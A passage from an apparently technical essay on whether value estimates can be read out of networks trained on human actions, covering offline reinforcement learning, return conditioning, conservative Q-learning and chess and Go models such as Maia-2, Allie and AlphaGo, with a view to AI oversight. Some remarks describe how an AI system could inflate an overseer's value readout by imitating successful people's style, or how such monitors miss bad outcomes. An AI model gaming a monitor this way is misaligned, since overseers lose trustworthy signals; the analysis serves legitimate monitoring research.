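where the sum runs over the levels of skill. Choosing a move doesn't change the player's skill, so the effect of choosing it requires P(skill) in place of P(skill | move). With equal numbers of masters and novices, this gives 50% for the sacrifice and 60% for the quiet move, which restores the right order. For a player known to be a novice, the figures are 20% and 30%.

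*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses what happens when a predictive model acts and then treats its own actions as evidence. In the paper's example, an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records that don't show what the expert knew can only pick a box at random. But every recorded choice was correct, so once the model has picked a box, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there. Treating the choice as an intervention, which carries no information about where the prize is, gives the correct probability of one half.

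If an overseer took a value readout just after such a choice, the readout could indicate certain success whichever box the system had opened. The error can also build up over several actions. Suppose a novice copies three moves, each of which masters play three times as often as novices do. Starting from even odds, a predictor that treats the moves as evidence of skill would put the odds that the player is a master at 27 to 1. If masters win 80% of the time from this position and novices 20%, it would predict a 78% chance of winning for a player who has a 20% chance. An AI system could raise the readout in the same way, by imitating the style of successful people.

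The problem disappears if the predictor can see the confounder. Chess records often include the players' ratings, so an overseer can give the predictor the rating of the player being monitored. Ortega and colleagues point out that in some domains the observations are detailed enough to reveal the missing information. Otherwise, correcting for a hidden confounder requires knowing which variables cause which, and an overseer may not be able to learn this from a record of actions and observations alone.

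Logs omit many of the reasons people act. Suppose experienced engineers delete a database table only after confirming by phone that a backup exists. The logs contain the deletions but not the calls, so deleting tables looks safe. A predictor trained on these logs would assign the same high value when an AI agent deletes a table without checking for a backup.

### Luck taken for skill

A predictor can also use recorded outcomes to predict what people did when things went well. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to predict each action from the past situations and actions and the return the agent went on to collect. To use the network as a policy, an engineer specifies a high return and carries out the actions it predicts. On Atari games and simulated robot tasks, this matched or beat leading offline methods that learned without a model of the environment.

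The method goes wrong when returns depend on chance. Suppose a gamble returns 10 with probability 5% and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.5, while a safe option always returns 1. Every record with a return of 10 comes from the gamble, so a network conditioned on a return of 10 will always gamble and will average half the return of the safe option.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the policy that a perfectly trained network would follow:

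π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) × P(g|s,a) / P(g|s),

where g is the requested return and β is the behaviour policy. The network keeps the recorded habits and reweights them by how often each action led to exactly that return, so a common bad action can count as much as a rare good one. Suppose players choose a strong move in 10 of 100 games and win 9 of them, and choose a weak move in the other 90 and also win 9. Half of the wins come from each move. A network asked for a win will pick the weak move half the time and win 50% of its games, although the strong move wins 90%. Asking for a loss is worse, and wins and losses are the only returns in the data.

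The overseer can still recover the right values from the network's probabilities by applying Bayes' rule. The strong move accounts for half of the wins, wins make up 18% of all games, and players choose the move 10% of the time, so its chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.18 / 0.10 = 0.90. The same calculation gives 0.10 for the weak move. An overseer who takes a high probability of a move given a win as a sign that the move is good has not corrected for how often players choose it. Making that correction does not remove confounding.

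In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested return conditioning on a task with one safe action, which always paid 1, and two gambles. One gamble paid 1 half the time but lost 2.5 on average. The recorded agent chose among the three actions at random, so a third of the records with a return of 1 came from this gamble. An agent that copies those records therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17. Decision Transformer scored −0.02 at best, compared with 1.0 for a method that learned action values. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames did not improve Decision Transformer's performance.

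Paster and colleagues proposed grouping the records so that the groups reveal what the agent did but not how chance turned out, and labelling each record with its group's average return. This scored 1.0 on the gambling task and 0.81 on 2048, where the maximum on each was 1. On 2048, Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and the method that learned action values scored 0.70. The method of Paster and colleagues needs a good model of how the environment responds to actions, and its training can be sensitive to the settings. Luck is a danger when a method treats the actions found in successful records as the actions that cause success. A value readout fitted directly to results has less trouble with luck, because with enough examples it learns the average result.

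Return conditioning also has theoretical limits. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the resulting policy falls short of the requested return by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is the share of records with the requested return, and H is the number of steps. For 10 steps with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the bound is 12. If each step pays at most 1, the total can't exceed 10, so even slight randomness makes the guarantee empty.

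Even without randomness, return conditioning can still need an enormous amount of data. In one example, an engineer must request a high return to get the better first action, but with 20 steps, fewer than one record in ten billion has a return that high. Learning action values requires examples of the individual steps but not of a whole successful run. Value learning can also join parts of different records, which researchers call stitching. If some players reach a good endgame and then blunder, while others start from that endgame and win, value learning can combine the first group's opening with the second group's endgame. In general, return conditioning cannot do this, even with unlimited data.

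### Values for actions nobody took

Stitching lets a system do better than any recorded agent, but it requires estimating values for policies that are not in the data. Such a policy may choose actions that are not in the data either. A network will still output a value for these actions, based on whatever similarities it has learned, and that value may be badly wrong. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

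Choosing the maximum turns such errors into overestimates. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are each worth 0.5, and their estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will average 0.65, or 0.75 if there are a hundred actions. Temporal-difference learning then uses this overestimate as a target for the preceding situation. If choosing among ten actions adds 0.15 at each of five steps, the first estimate comes to 1.25, which is more than a certain win is worth.

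A system that can try its actions will discover most of these mistakes, because when it takes an overestimated action, it gets less reward than it predicted and lowers its estimate. An offline learner can't try its actions, so the mistakes go uncorrected. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated one-legged robot. They trained one agent by trial and error, and trained a second, offline agent with the same algorithm using only the first agent's records. Although both agents had the same data, the offline agent did much worse in every trial. When they gave the offline agent a million steps from an expert instead, it soon began to choose actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates grew without limit.

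The failure also occurs outside robotics. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on Atari games, using data from a single policy for each game. The algorithms did worse than the policy that produced the data, and the strongest of them also had stable value estimates. Methods have improved since, but *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still starts from the same problem. The learned policy may select actions that are rare in the data, and errors in their estimated values can spread through the updates. A probe fitted on club games has the same weakness in positions that club players never reach.

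### Staying near the data

One remedy is to consider only actions that resemble recorded ones. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a separate network to propose actions typical of the data, allowed small adjustments to them, and chose the one with the highest estimated value. They proved that a simple version of this method, in an environment without randomness, does at least as well as the behaviour policy when starting from any recorded situation. The full method also did much better than a noisy expert after training on 100,000 steps from that expert, which acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions.

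The restriction to recorded actions rules out all unrecorded actions, including good ones. Similarly, an overseer who trusts a readout only where the monitored system acts as people do would have the least guidance when the system finds a plan people would not have thought of.

Conservative Q-learning uses a penalty instead of a fixed restriction. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add this term to the usual training error:

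α × (average Q of the actions the new policy favours − average Q of the recorded actions).

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the term lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours more than the recorded agents did. Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the new policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value. The guarantee applies to the policy's average and not to each action, and the proof covers only some kinds of neural network. They also compared the estimates with the returns that the policies really collected, using three sets of data from a simulated one-legged robot. A positive number is an overestimate:

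| Method | Medium and expert data | Mixed data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| Lower of two networks' estimates | +3.7 million | +15 million | +26 trillion |
| Lowest of 20 networks' estimates | +24,050 | +2,470 | +885,000 |
| A method that keeps the policy near the data | +66 | +1,399 | +4 |

Taking the lowest estimate from several networks is a common precaution against overestimation, but it did not prevent it here because every network's estimate was far too high. Conservative Q-learning slightly underestimated the return each time.

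The amount of pessimism depends on how unusual an action is, whether or not it is good. Suppose the new policy chooses one of two actions 90% of the time. If the recorded agents chose that action half the time, the penalty lowers the estimated value of the situation by 0.64α, leaving aside later steps and sampling error. If they chose it 10% of the time, the reduction is 7.1α. A good move that few people play would therefore look worse than an equally good common one. Used as a reward, such an estimate discourages the system from exploiting the readout's mistakes, but also from improving on people. Used as a monitor, it would raise false alarms about harmless but unusual behaviour, because a low reading could mean either that things are going badly or that the data contain few similar cases.

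Implicit Q-learning, introduced by Kostrikov and colleagues, avoids evaluating unrecorded actions while it learns values. It replaces the average over recorded actions with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to errors on one side. At a setting of 0.9, training counts an error nine times as heavily when the estimate is below an action's value as when it is above. For the club player who usually exchanges queens, the average is 0.59, the 0.9 expectile is 0.68, and the best recorded action is worth 0.70. Raising the setting towards 1 brings the estimate closer to the best recorded action's value.

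Taking an expectile directly over outcomes would overvalue actions that occasionally pay off by luck. For the gamble that pays 10 with probability 5%, the 0.9 expectile of the payoffs is 3.2, which makes the gamble look better than a sure 1. Implicit Q-learning first averages over the random outcomes of each action, which gives the correct value of 0.5, and only then takes the expectile over actions.

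The results on D4RL show when it is enough to know the behaviour policy's value. Each figure is a total of normalised scores, with nine datasets in the walking and running tasks and six in the mazes:

| Method | Walking and running | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the behaviour policy's value | 685 | 125 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 698 | 304 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 692 | 378 |

The walking and running data include many nearly optimal trajectories, so improving the behaviour policy once works about as well as any other method. The data for the larger mazes include few or none, so a system has to combine parts of different trajectories to find a route.

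A high expectile helped in the mazes but makes training harder. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting it too high cut the total return by 16.2%. Implicit Q-learning also requires engineers to train a separate policy on the learned values, and that policy can still choose actions that aren't in the data. *Physical AI* (2026) reviews conservative methods, implicit Q-learning and newer sequence-based value models, and concludes that none of them creates evidence about outcomes missing from the data.

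Engineers can also learn a model of the environment and use it to predict where unrecorded actions would lead. According to *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), this approach models the environment's dynamics explicitly, but the result then depends on how well the model estimates rewards and transitions. For an AI agent working in a company, the model would have to predict how colleagues, customers and software would respond to something nobody had tried.

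### Accurate values and good policies

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that the method of training a policy often mattered more than the method of learning the values it was trained on. Researchers had often blamed inaccurate values when offline learning did badly. The paper reports 15,488 training runs in eight simulated environments, which separately varied how much data was used to learn the values and how much to train the policy. In one walking task, a policy that imitated recorded actions, with more weight on those of high advantage, scored 99. A policy trained to raise the estimated value directly while staying near the data scored 191 with the same kind of value estimates. The main exception was a large maze with rare rewards and long, poor-quality recorded runs, where learning the values was the harder part.

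Park and colleagues also found that policies often failed because they reached unfamiliar situations. When the policies continued training by trial and error, in many environments they became more accurate in the situations they reached themselves, while their accuracy in recorded situations hardly changed. Data from experts with random noise added to their actions often led to better policies than cleaner data, because the noise took the experts into a wider range of situations.

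These results are encouraging for using recorded values as a reward, at least where rewards are as clear as in these tasks. In many tasks, adjusting a policy's actions toward higher estimated value improved its performance during use, so the estimates evidently held useful information that the policy had not learned. But Park and colleagues measured the policies' performance, not the accuracy of the values, and values good enough to train a policy can still mislead a monitor, as with shaped rewards.

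The result on noisy experts also matters for choosing data. The guarantee for the reward inside a language model's logits assumed writers who rarely choose badly, but records of mistakes are useful for learning values from outcomes because they show what happens after a bad choice.

Recent work on robots uses such records. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) trained a value function on 652.5 hours of robot data. About a third of it came from failed attempts, which ordinary imitation learning can't use because it would copy them. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) checked whether value estimates followed a task's overall progress and ranked nearby moments correctly. Estimates that were more reliable by these measures led to better robot performance, and the full system succeeded in 86% of attempts at inserting a chip with millimetre accuracy and 84% at taking apart block structures. This is consistent with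 Park and colleagues' finding that other steps often limit performance more than value estimates do, because bad estimates can still do harm.

When training data come from different sources, it is again unclear whose value the network estimates. *ROVE* (2026) learns a single value function from a humanoid robot's own runs, from moments when a person took over the controls, and from videos of people doing tasks themselves. The estimate is deliberately optimistic, to help the robot learn from the best of this mixed experience. It could overestimate how well the robot would do alone, because a person may be able to recover from a slip when the robot cannot.

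Collecting results from the agent the overseer wants to monitor would address this problem directly, because that agent's policy would then be the behaviour policy. Engineers can do this with a robot that inserts chips, where success is easy to check. They would have to collect new results as the agent's policy changed, and this approach helps little with tasks whose results people can't judge.

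## What chess models trained on human moves know

Chess is a good test of whether a predictor learns value, because millions of human games are public, along with the players' ratings and the results. Several groups have trained networks to predict human moves and found that the networks represent the position and the players' strength, but nobody seems to have tested whether a network trained only on moves also represents who is winning.

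### The board and the players' strength

The most direct evidence comes from Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, which studies two next-character predictors. The larger one has 50 million parameters and learned from 16 million games on Lichess. Karvonen never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but 99.8% of its moves were legal. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn, so it was not just repeating games it had memorised.

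To find out whether the network kept track of the position, Karvonen fitted a linear probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe had to say which piece stood on the square, or that it was empty. A further probe sorted players by strength, as described earlier. The table compares these probes with probes fitted to the same network with random weights:

| Probe | Trained network | Random weights |
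|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 99.6% | 74.7% |
| Weak or strong player | 90.5% | 69.3% |

The random network does fairly well on squares partly because empty ones are easy to guess. The skill test is also easier than it sounds because it excludes players rated between 1550 and 2050, and most games in the data fall between 1550 and 1900. When Karvonen used a probe to predict White's exact rating, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a random network.

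A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen also tested whether changing the activations changed the network's moves. In one experiment, he picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's probe direction from the activations. If the network relied on this representation, its next moves should be legal on a board without the piece. The share of its moves that were legal on that board rose from 40.5% to 92.0%.

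For skill, Karvonen took the average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this difference, called a skill vector, should make the network predict the moves of stronger players. The network then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish. These are its scores, counting a draw as half a win:

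| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The large gain on the randomised boards suggests that the network could play better than it did. Random moves look like the moves of weak players, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The network probably played badly because it was predicting the moves of weak players. The gain from the normal starting position was much smaller, perhaps because the average player in the data was already stronger than the network.

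### Whose chances a readout would describe

Karvonen's results show that a network can infer the players' strength from their moves. A value read out from the network may therefore reflect the chances of players of the inferred strength, as in the earlier example of a novice who copied masters' moves and seemed likely to win.

The network made the opposite error on the randomised boards. It treated the game as one between weak players, although no weak player had chosen the 20 random moves. It could make the same mistake with an AI system whose moves look strange to people.

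When both players seem weak, the readout should move towards an even game, because weak players often lose a lead. Suppose a player who is a rook ahead wins 95% of games between masters and 75% of games between novices. If the network misclassifies two strong programs as novices, its readout for the losing side would be 25% instead of 5%. A monitor that raises an alarm when the value falls below 10% would then miss that side's poor position.

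An overseer could try to correct the inferred strength by adding a skill vector or by supplying the players' ratings, which several newer networks take as input. But a rating describes how people of a certain strength play, and a program that matches a grandmaster's results may win and lose in quite different positions. Ratings are also often unavailable outside chess.

### When a network plays below its knowledge

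In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a single network on 169 million Lichess games to predict human moves at any stated rating, with ratings grouped into 11 bands. The first part of the network processes only the position, and the ratings enter in later layers. Changing only the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing only the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%.

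Tang and colleagues also came close to testing for value when they fitted linear probes to predict Stockfish's evaluation of a position from Maia-2's activations. In the layers after the ratings enter the model, the probes' predictions improved as the stated rating rose. Probes for simple facts, such as whether the player has two bishops, worked about equally well at every rating.

One explanation is that Maia-2 represents the position less accurately when it imitates a weaker player. Another is that it accurately represents the weaker player's chances, which differ more from Stockfish's evaluation because Stockfish assumes near-perfect play. The probes cannot distinguish these explanations because their labels came from Stockfish rather than from the results of games at each rating. Maia-2 also has a value head trained on game results, so even a clear finding would not show what a network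 learns from moves alone.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether Maia-2 loses knowledge when it imitates a weak player or keeps the knowledge without using it. They defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces or a piece has more attackers than defenders. They fitted linear probes for each concept at each rating. The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes fitted at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

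This stability is somewhat expected, because all the concepts are facts about the current board, and Maia-2 processes the board before it uses the ratings. The result still shows that the later layers preserve this information even when the predicted move does not reflect it.

Jiao and colleagues then tested whether the activations contained enough information to choose a good move. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but the best move at higher ones. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. In 93.6% of these positions, the lowest-rated prediction failed to deal with at least one of the 172 concepts that the higher-rated prediction handled correctly.

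For each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters. The training labels were the best moves. In a separate experiment, they left the output layer alone and strengthened features of the activations associated with the concept. The table gives the share of new positions in which each version chose the best move:

| Version of Maia-2 | Ratings below 1200 | Ratings 1800–1999 |
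|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Random features strengthened | 16.3% | 89.4% |
| Concept's features strengthened | 42.7% | 90.7% |
| Output layer retrained | 82.8% | 91.2% |

The output layer can only take weighted sums of its input activations, so the activations behind the weak play must have held most of the information needed to find the best move. Retraining the layer on activations from the highest rating alone worked almost as well, reaching 80.0% in the lowest band. This makes it unlikely that the new layer had only learned to correct mistakes typical of the weak setting.

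An overseer therefore can't assume that a network lacks knowledge just because it plays badly. The same activations can be used to predict what a weak player will do and to judge what that player should do. They may also support more than one estimate of a position's value. If so, a readout fitted to the results of weak players would estimate their chances, while one fitted to Stockfish's evaluations of the same positions would estimate something closer to the value under perfect play.

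However, the retraining needed correct answers, which an overseer may not have. It also covered only positions that Maia-2 already solves when given a high rating, so it did not uncover abilities beyond those the network shows in its strongest setting. The retraining did not produce a better player in general. At ratings of 1200 and above, an output layer retrained for one concept did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts.

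The concepts are also far from an estimate of value. None involves planning several moves ahead, and recognising that a knight attacks two pieces does not settle whether the attack wins the game. Jiao and colleagues did not probe for the probability of winning, and they note that their experiments do not show that language models work the same way.

### Playing better than the people in the data

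A network can play better than everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a sampling temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always plays its most likely move, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

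The paper explains the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose equally among six mistakes, each with a probability of 10%. A network that learns these frequencies and picks moves at the same rates also finds the best move 40% of the time, but if it always plays the most likely move, it finds the best one every time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that the vote is necessary. If the players contribute equally to the data in every position, a network that copies their frequencies exactly cannot do better on average than the best player. The vote does not help when players share a mistake. If half of them choose the same bad move and 40% choose the best one, the low-temperature network will always play the bad move. This may be why the third network failed to improve, since the moves in its training data varied less than in the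 other two datasets.

For the network trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. The network also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Voting mattered most in a small number of positions, and in some positions the gain in the chance of winning was more than 5 percentage points.

A network can find the most popular move without representing who is winning, so strong play at a low temperature is not evidence that it has a value estimate to extract. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this removal of scattered errors skill denoising. They distinguish it from skill selection and skill generalization, two other ways a model can surpass its sources.

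The vote also creates a mismatch between the readout and the agent. At a low temperature, the network plays better than the recorded players did. A readout fitted to those players' results would therefore tend to underestimate the network's chances, even though the same network produces both the moves and the activations.

### Networks that also predict results

Some developers train models of human play on results as well as moves, so the models learn value directly. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes one called Allie, trained on 91 million fast games from Lichess. Given both players' ratings and the moves so far, Allie predicts the next move, how long the player will think, and who will win.

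Allie's value head is a single linear layer, followed by a function that keeps the output between −1 and 1. It uses the same activations as the layer that predicts moves, so it is much like a linear probe, except that training on results also shaped those activations. Allie shows that one set of activations can support good predictions of both moves and results, but not that learning to predict moves would have been enough to make the results predictable from them.

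The estimates from Allie's value head correlated with game results about as closely as Stockfish's did after searching a million positions, and slightly more closely at some stages of the game. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues note that Allie had the players' ratings as input and Stockfish did not, which may explain the difference.

The estimates were also good enough to improve Allie's play. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at a level of 2136 when it chose moves from its predictions alone, and at 2528 when it searched through possible continuations and used the value head to judge the positions it reached. Allie never learned from an engine's evaluations, so it had learned something from the results of human games that it did not use when it only imitated human moves.

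Allie also learned when people resign. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions in which the human player did, and in only 0.1% of the others. The rule for resigning required the model to rate resignation as more likely than any legal move and the value head's output for Allie's side to be below −0.9. Allie did not perfectly match how people play when losing, though. One opponent, rated 2004, found it too willing to exchange pieces when it was a piece behind, which club players usually avoid. This is only one comment, from someone who knew they were playing a program.

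When Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained Allie on half as many games, its predictions of results began to overfit, getting worse on new games as training continued, but its predictions of moves did not. A game provides dozens of moves to learn from but only one result, and most records of long projects will similarly contain many steps but only one result.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced a newer family of models called Maia-3, which also predict both moves and results. On a shared test set of 884,049 positions, the models chose the same move as the human player this often:

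| Model | Parameters | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Small versions of Maia-3 predicted whether a human game would end in a win, a draw or a loss with an accuracy of 62.6% to 62.8%. Similar networks trained on games that the chess engine Leela played against itself reached about 89%. Estimates for human games can be good even when accuracy is this low. If White wins 60% of games from some position, predicting a White win will be wrong 40% of the time, even if the network's estimate of 0.60 is exactly right. A better test of the estimates is whether players win about 60% of the games for which the network estimates 0.60.

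Better move prediction also brought little improvement in predicting results. Among Monroe and colleagues' small versions, move accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 55.4%, while result accuracy differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The range of move accuracy is narrow, and a limit on how predictable human games are could have hidden a real improvement in the value estimates. But the comparison is no evidence that an overseer can judge a network's value estimates by how well it predicts actions.

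### The missing test

No published work appears to test whether a network trained only on human moves represents the probability of winning. Karvonen probed for board state and player skill, but not for value. Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3 were all trained on game results as well as moves.

*Transcendence* plots its network's activations by similarity and colours them by Stockfish's estimate of who is winning. Positions where the game is already decided appear apart from opening positions, but the plot does not measure how accurately one could read out the value. The game records used for training also included the results, so training directly encouraged the network to learn who was winning.

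*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. It trained networks on Lichess moves together with the final position of each game, then tested them on sorting positions into nine bands by Stockfish score, from clearly lost to clearly won. But the training data described the board directly, and the labels assumed near-perfect play rather than the way the recorded players actually played.

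A direct test would be to train a network on the moves from game records with the results removed, then fit a probe to the results of human games. A successful probe would still be hard to interpret, because it might recover only the piece count. Karvonen's linear probes can identify nearly every piece, so a weighted sum of the same activations can approximate that count even if the network never combined the pieces into an estimate of value.

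Karvonen's interventions suggest a stronger test. An experimenter could shift the activations in the direction that the probe associates with winning, while keeping the network's representation of the pieces unchanged. If the network uses an estimate of value to predict moves, it should then predict more of the exchanges club players make when ahead and fewer of the desperate attacks they try when behind.

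## Value estimates built into chess and Go programs

Many of the strongest chess and Go programs contain a value head, which their developers trained to predict the result of the game. An overseer can read this estimate directly, without searching the activations for it or asking whether it is about winning, so value heads are a favourable case for trusting a network's estimate of value. Where they fail, a probe fitted to a network trained only to predict moves is unlikely to do better.

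### AlphaGo's predictions of moves and results

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had separate policy and value networks. Its developers trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself. They trained the value network to predict the winner from a single position.

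They first trained the value network on human games, scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on but 0.37 on new ones, so it had partly memorised the results. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1. As with Allie, there were far fewer results than moves to learn from, because the almost 30 million positions came from only 160,000 games.

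The developers then had the improved policy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, which shows that the network was hardly memorising. The drop from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret, because the test positions had also changed and some positions are less predictable than others.

With self-play, the network also estimated the winning chances of AlphaGo's own policy instead of those of human players. An overseer with records of human projects usually couldn't generate millions more, as self-play did with Go games.

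AlphaGo's model of human play also shows why a move's probability is a poor guide to its value. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee surprised the commentators, and the model had put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo chose it anyway, because its search also took the likely results into account, and won the game. An overseer applying the softmax rule with the club player's temperature of 0.28 would have valued the move 2.4 lower than one with a probability of one half, on a scale where a win is worth only 1 more than a loss.

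### Choosing moves with a value head

Later programs, such as AlphaZero and the open-source Leela, combine the two predictions in one network with a policy head and a value head. They choose moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a line of moves to a position it has not yet evaluated, runs the network there, and passes the value estimate back along the line. The search visits a move more often if the policy head rates it as likely or if it has led to good estimates. The program then plays the move with the most visits.

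The programs learn by playing against themselves. Training adjusts the policy head to match each move's share of the search visits, and the value head to match the final result. The value head therefore estimates the program's chances when both sides choose moves by search.

A program can also use the value head without a search, by trying each legal move and choosing the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared this with playing the policy head's most likely move. The table gives the share of 10,000 chess puzzles that each method solved, with its rating from a tournament among programs in brackets:

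| Program | Policy head only | Value head only | Both heads with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 56.1% (1777) | 82.0% (1992) | 95.6% (2470) |
| Leela | 88.6% (2292) | 95.9% (2418) | 99.6% (2858) |

The value head did better than the policy head in both programs, but it had to evaluate about 30 positions for each move, while the policy head needed only one.

### Training on values or on moves

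Ruoss and colleagues also tested what a chess network learns from different training targets. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and labelled them with Stockfish. One network learned to predict the chance of winning after a given move, a second the chance of winning from a given position, and a third Stockfish's best move. The third network therefore imitated a very strong program, unlike the models of human chess play discussed earlier. All three had 9 million parameters:

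| Training target | Puzzles solved | Best move chosen | Agreement with Stockfish's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 |
| State value | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 |

The last column shows how closely the network's ranking of all the legal moves matches Stockfish's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Action values probably did best because there were more of them. The full dataset contains 15.3 billion action values, one for every legal move, but only about 530 million state values and best moves. A comparison with equal amounts of data largely confirmed this.

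The imitating network chose the best move almost as often as the state-value network, but its ranking of the moves agreed with Stockfish's only about half as well. Like the behaviour of the error-free agent discussed earlier, its training labels identified only the best move. An overseer can't conclude from a network's good choices that its probabilities are very informative about the alternatives.

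Without any search, the largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people. Ruoss and colleagues still had to correct its estimates in two situations. One was when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. The network could not detect such moves because its input left out most of the game's history, so the researchers set their value to 50% by hand.

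The other problem arose when the network was winning easily. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. With several moves tied near 100%, the program sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any, and could end up drawing or losing. To prevent this, they had Stockfish step in when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%, first to confirm the scores and then to choose among the moves. An AI agent rewarded for a high estimate could get stuck in the same way, because it gains almost nothing by finishing a task once the estimate is near 100%.

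### Probing for the knowledge behind an estimate

Probes can help show what a value head bases its estimates on. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues fitted linear probes to AlphaZero's activations on every position from 100,000 games. They took the labels from the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation formula, including material, king safety and mobility (how freely a side's pieces can move).

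Researchers have used chess concepts such as material, mobility and king safety to predict AlphaZero's value estimates. Material predicted the estimates best early in training, while mobility and king safety became more important later. This kind of test can show whether an estimate reflects more than a piece count.

Labels can also come from people's comments on a game. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected about 458,000 comments that volunteers had written while reviewing other players' Go games. They trained linear probes on a network's activations to predict whether the comment on a position contained a particular word. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing,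 and 1 is perfect.

The experiments used two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played like a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, was trained with reinforcement learning and could beat top professionals.

| Word | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
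| Atari (a threat to capture) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut (a move that separates two groups) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Despite the difference in strength, the two networks' scores correlated at 0.97 across all the words. Many of the low scores reflect noisy labels, because reviewers often don't mention obvious things. For patterns that a program could identify from the board, such as walls and cuts, the average scores were 0.96 and 0.98.

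Probes for some ordinary words also scored highly. Those for "opponents", which Tomlin and colleagues included as a control, reached 0.85 and 0.89, higher than the probes for "ko". They think such words are predictable because they tend to appear alongside certain Go terms. An overseer who fitted a probe to reviewers' praise could likewise get a misleadingly high score, since praise may be more common in certain kinds of position.

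A network may also fail to learn something that matters for winning, such as how ladders work in Go. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group while the other keeps extending it, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. A single distant stone can decide whether the group escapes.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on 1 million games between highly ranked human players. One used only convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring points. The other, ResTNet, also had three transformer blocks, which can relate distant points directly. They then froze both networks and trained an extra output on each to predict whether the group in a ladder would escape.

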